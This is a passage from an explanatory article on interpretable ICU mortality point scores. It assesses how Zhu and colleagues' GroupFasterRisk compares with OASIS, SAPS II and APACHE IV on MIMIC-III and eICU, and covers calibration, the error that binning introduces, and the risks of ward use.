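Users can also force the points in a row to only rise or only fall as the variable increases. If every weight for a variable is zero or negative, as in the age row, the points can only rise with its value. Without such a constraint, the algorithm gave patients with a GCS of 3 fewer points than those with slightly higher scores. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of patients with a GCS of 3. Planned anaesthesia may also have contributed.

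Constraining a few rows raised the AUROC in other hospitals by 0.001 to 0.004. The constraint is applied before training, so the algorithm can adjust the other rows to fit, which it cannot do when a row is edited afterwards with GAM Changer. However, the constraint cannot yet require a U-shape, which a doctor would expect for temperature or breathing rate.

### Several scores from one run

Before rounding, the algorithm looks for alternatives to its best solution. It removes one cut-off, tries others in its place, and keeps the replacement if the log loss stays within a tolerance chosen by the user. After doing this for every cut-off, it rounds the best few solutions and returns them as separate scores. Producing ten scores with ten variables took about 17 minutes on a laptop, no longer than producing three.

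Near-equal scores exist because clinical measurements overlap. A cut-off on urea, for example, can often replace one on creatinine with little loss of fit.

A clinician could use this freedom to pick the score whose tests the unit already does for every patient, or to reject one with an implausible row. But the choice is limited because, as Zhu and colleagues describe the procedure, each alternative differs from the best solution by a single swapped cut-off. A unit that wanted a score without blood tests would probably have to remove those variables and run the algorithm again. Zhu and colleagues did not test how clinicians choose, but the Münster doctors disagreed over which curves to accept, which suggests that different clinicians would pick different scores.

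### Accuracy in Boston and in 208 other hospitals

The test in other hospitals used the eICU database. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes its 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. These hospitals subscribed to a Philips service in which staff at a remote centre help monitor intensive-care patients. The Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's data did not take part, so the two databases are independent.

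Zhu and colleagues tested their scores on roughly 109,000 eICU patients. They compared the scores with OASIS, SAPS II and two versions of APACHE IV, a much longer successor to APACHE II. APACHE IV requires the reason for admission, which is hard to extract from MIMIC-III.

| Score | Variables | AUROC, MIMIC-III | AUPRC, MIMIC-III | AUROC, eICU | AUPRC, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.368 | 0.844 | 0.437 |
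| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.314 | 0.805 | 0.361 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.403 | 0.859 | 0.476 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.342 | 0.844 | 0.433 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.443 | 0.864 | 0.495 |
| APACHE IV | 142 | – | – | 0.871 | 0.487 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | – | – | 0.873 | 0.489 |

The MIMIC-III columns favour the new scores because these were trained on other patients in the same hospital. The 15-variable score's lead over SAPS II in AUROC falls from 0.041 on MIMIC-III to 0.015 on eICU, though the ten-variable score keeps its lead over OASIS. Every score, old and new, did better on eICU, so the eICU patients were probably easier to rank. The new scores may therefore still have lost some performance when applied to eICU. Measuring that loss would require comparing them with a score trained on eICU itself, as in the Dresden study.

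The 40-variable score ranked patients slightly less well than APACHE IVa by AUROC and slightly better by AUPRC. Zhu and colleagues report that the AUPRC difference is statistically significant, but their test compared five samples of 50,000 patients each. Samples that large, drawn from a group of 109,000, must overlap heavily, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The difference in length, 40 variables against 142, is also smaller than it looks, because many of APACHE IV's variables are probably alternative admission diagnoses, and each patient has only one.

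Comparing the 15-variable and 40-variable scores is more useful for a ward. The extra 25 variables raised the AUROC by 0.022 in Boston but by only 0.005 in the eICU hospitals.

Part of the gain over OASIS comes from more informative variables. Zhu and colleagues trained five other kinds of model on 14 variables chosen by GroupFasterRisk, and each did better than with the OASIS variables. But one version of the ten-variable score uses four blood test results (bilirubin, urea, pH and oxygen pressure). OASIS also has ten variables but is easier to complete because it deliberately avoids blood tests.

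In Zhu and colleagues' tests with all 49 variables, random forests had the highest AUROC and AUPRC. The 40-variable score came close but did not match them, although the paper describes its scores as on a par with opaque models. The score is easier to check because it has at most 82 numbers, compared with about a thousand for an EBM and a million for a random forest.

Scores made for one disease transferred badly. The ten-variable score trained on the 3,505 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis had an AUROC of 0.684 for eICU patients with sepsis. The version trained on all patients had an AUROC of 0.776 for the same group. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of training patients.

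### Calibration after a local correction

Zhu and colleagues also report the standardised mortality ratio, which divides the number of deaths by the number the score predicted. On MIMIC-III it was 0.99 to 1.00 for the new scores, 0.69 for OASIS and 0.49 for SAPS II. SAPS II therefore predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred. *A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)* (1993) used patients from 12 countries, so its risks would be expected to fit poorly at a Boston hospital a decade or more later.

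On eICU, the main comparison of calibration is unfair to the old scores. Zhu and colleagues used 2,000 eICU patients to correct the risks from the new scores, but left those from the old scores uncorrected. A supplementary analysis applies the same correction to every score, which removes most of the new scores' advantage. For women, the mortality ratio of SAPS II rises from 0.53 to 1.00. The 40-variable score and APACHE IVa then have identical Brier scores, 0.064 for women and 0.062 for men.

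Another measure, the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, sorts patients into ten groups by predicted risk and adds up the gaps between predicted and actual deaths, so lower is better. After the correction, the 15-variable score had a lower statistic than SAPS II (14 against 119 for women, 58 against 131 for men), but the ten-variable score had a higher one than OASIS (59 against 26 for women, 103 against 25 for men).

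A hospital adopting any of these scores should therefore correct the predicted risks with its own data. This leaves the points unchanged and requires only a new table to convert totals into percentages.

### What three age steps lose

An invented example shows what happens to one patient when a smooth curve becomes a row of points. Suppose the age curve is

$$f(\text{age}) = \frac{(\text{age}-20)^2}{2000}$$

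for patients spread evenly between 20 and 90. A designer cuts it into three steps, sets each step to the curve's average over that range, and rounds to whole points worth 0.5 each on the log-odds scale.

| Age | Average of the smooth curve | Points | Contribution on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–49 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 50–74 | 0.93 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 75–89 | 1.96 | 4 | 2.0 |

For a patient about to turn 75 whose other contributions, including the constant, add up to −2.5, the smooth curve gives a risk of 27% both the day before the birthday and the day after. The card gives 18% before and 38% after. Nearly all of this error comes from the steps. Without rounding, the card would give 17% before the birthday, even further from the smooth curve's 27%.

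Such errors are large for people near a cut-off but partly cancel over a population, so they barely affect the AUROC. Zhu and colleagues tried dividing continuous variables into 4 to 100 bins before training. The average AUROC on held-out patients was 0.840 with five bins and 0.828 with 100, probably because the finer bins let the algorithm fit noise. In EL-Manzalawy and colleagues' study, however, the algorithms predicted better from the original measurements than from OASIS points. The OASIS cut-offs came from other hospitals, so this loss may be due to badly placed cut-offs as well as too few of them.

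### Using a score on the ward

A point score loses detail, but staff can check it and use it without a computer. *FasterRisk*, which introduced the predecessor of GroupFasterRisk, notes that people can often memorise such scores or fit them on an index card. This ease of use mattered during the pandemic. The 4C Mortality Score for patients admitted to British hospitals with covid-19 has eight variables. According to *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, machine learning ranked patients only marginally better, needed many more inputs, and would have required an app or website, which is awkward to use in protective equipment.

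Researchers are still making new scores of this kind. *Risk Factors and Prediction Models for Early and Long-Term Mortality* used FasterRisk to build a seven-variable score for patients receiving a mechanical heart pump. The score's predicted 90-day death rates range from 3.6% to 75%.

A short card also makes strange rows easy to find. The 15-variable score gives 0 points, the fewest in the row, to patients whose lowest breathing rate was 9.5 breaths per minute or less, but OASIS gives 10 points to anyone below 6 because such slow breathing can be an emergency. A doctor would probably notice the strange row within minutes and could ask for a different score or correct the row by hand.

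Another risk is that staff may start to treat the cut-offs as rules. The oxygen row of the same card gives 6 points when the highest blood oxygen pressure was 116 mmHg or less, and 0 when it was above 378. Nobody can reach 378 while breathing ordinary air, so the patients with 0 points had received extra oxygen, perhaps during planned surgery. A doctor who read the row as a target would give patients far more oxygen than they need.

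Total scores can also serve as rules for decisions about care. The State of Oregon's *Introduction to Use of the Modified Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (MSOFA)* describes a severity score that hospitals can use to decide who gets priority when there is too little intensive care for everyone. Unbound Medicine's *Severity of Illness Scoring* mentions using APACHE II to help decide whether to consider a particular drug for sepsis.

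When care depends on whether a total crosses a limit, a small difference in points can make a large difference in care. In the invented example, the birthday adds two points, which could move the patient across a limit. The decision also changes the records used to train the next score. If patients above a limit get better treatment, a retrained score may give them too few points, as happened with asthma in the pneumonia models. If they are refused intensive care, more of them will die, and the new records will make it look as if they were beyond help.
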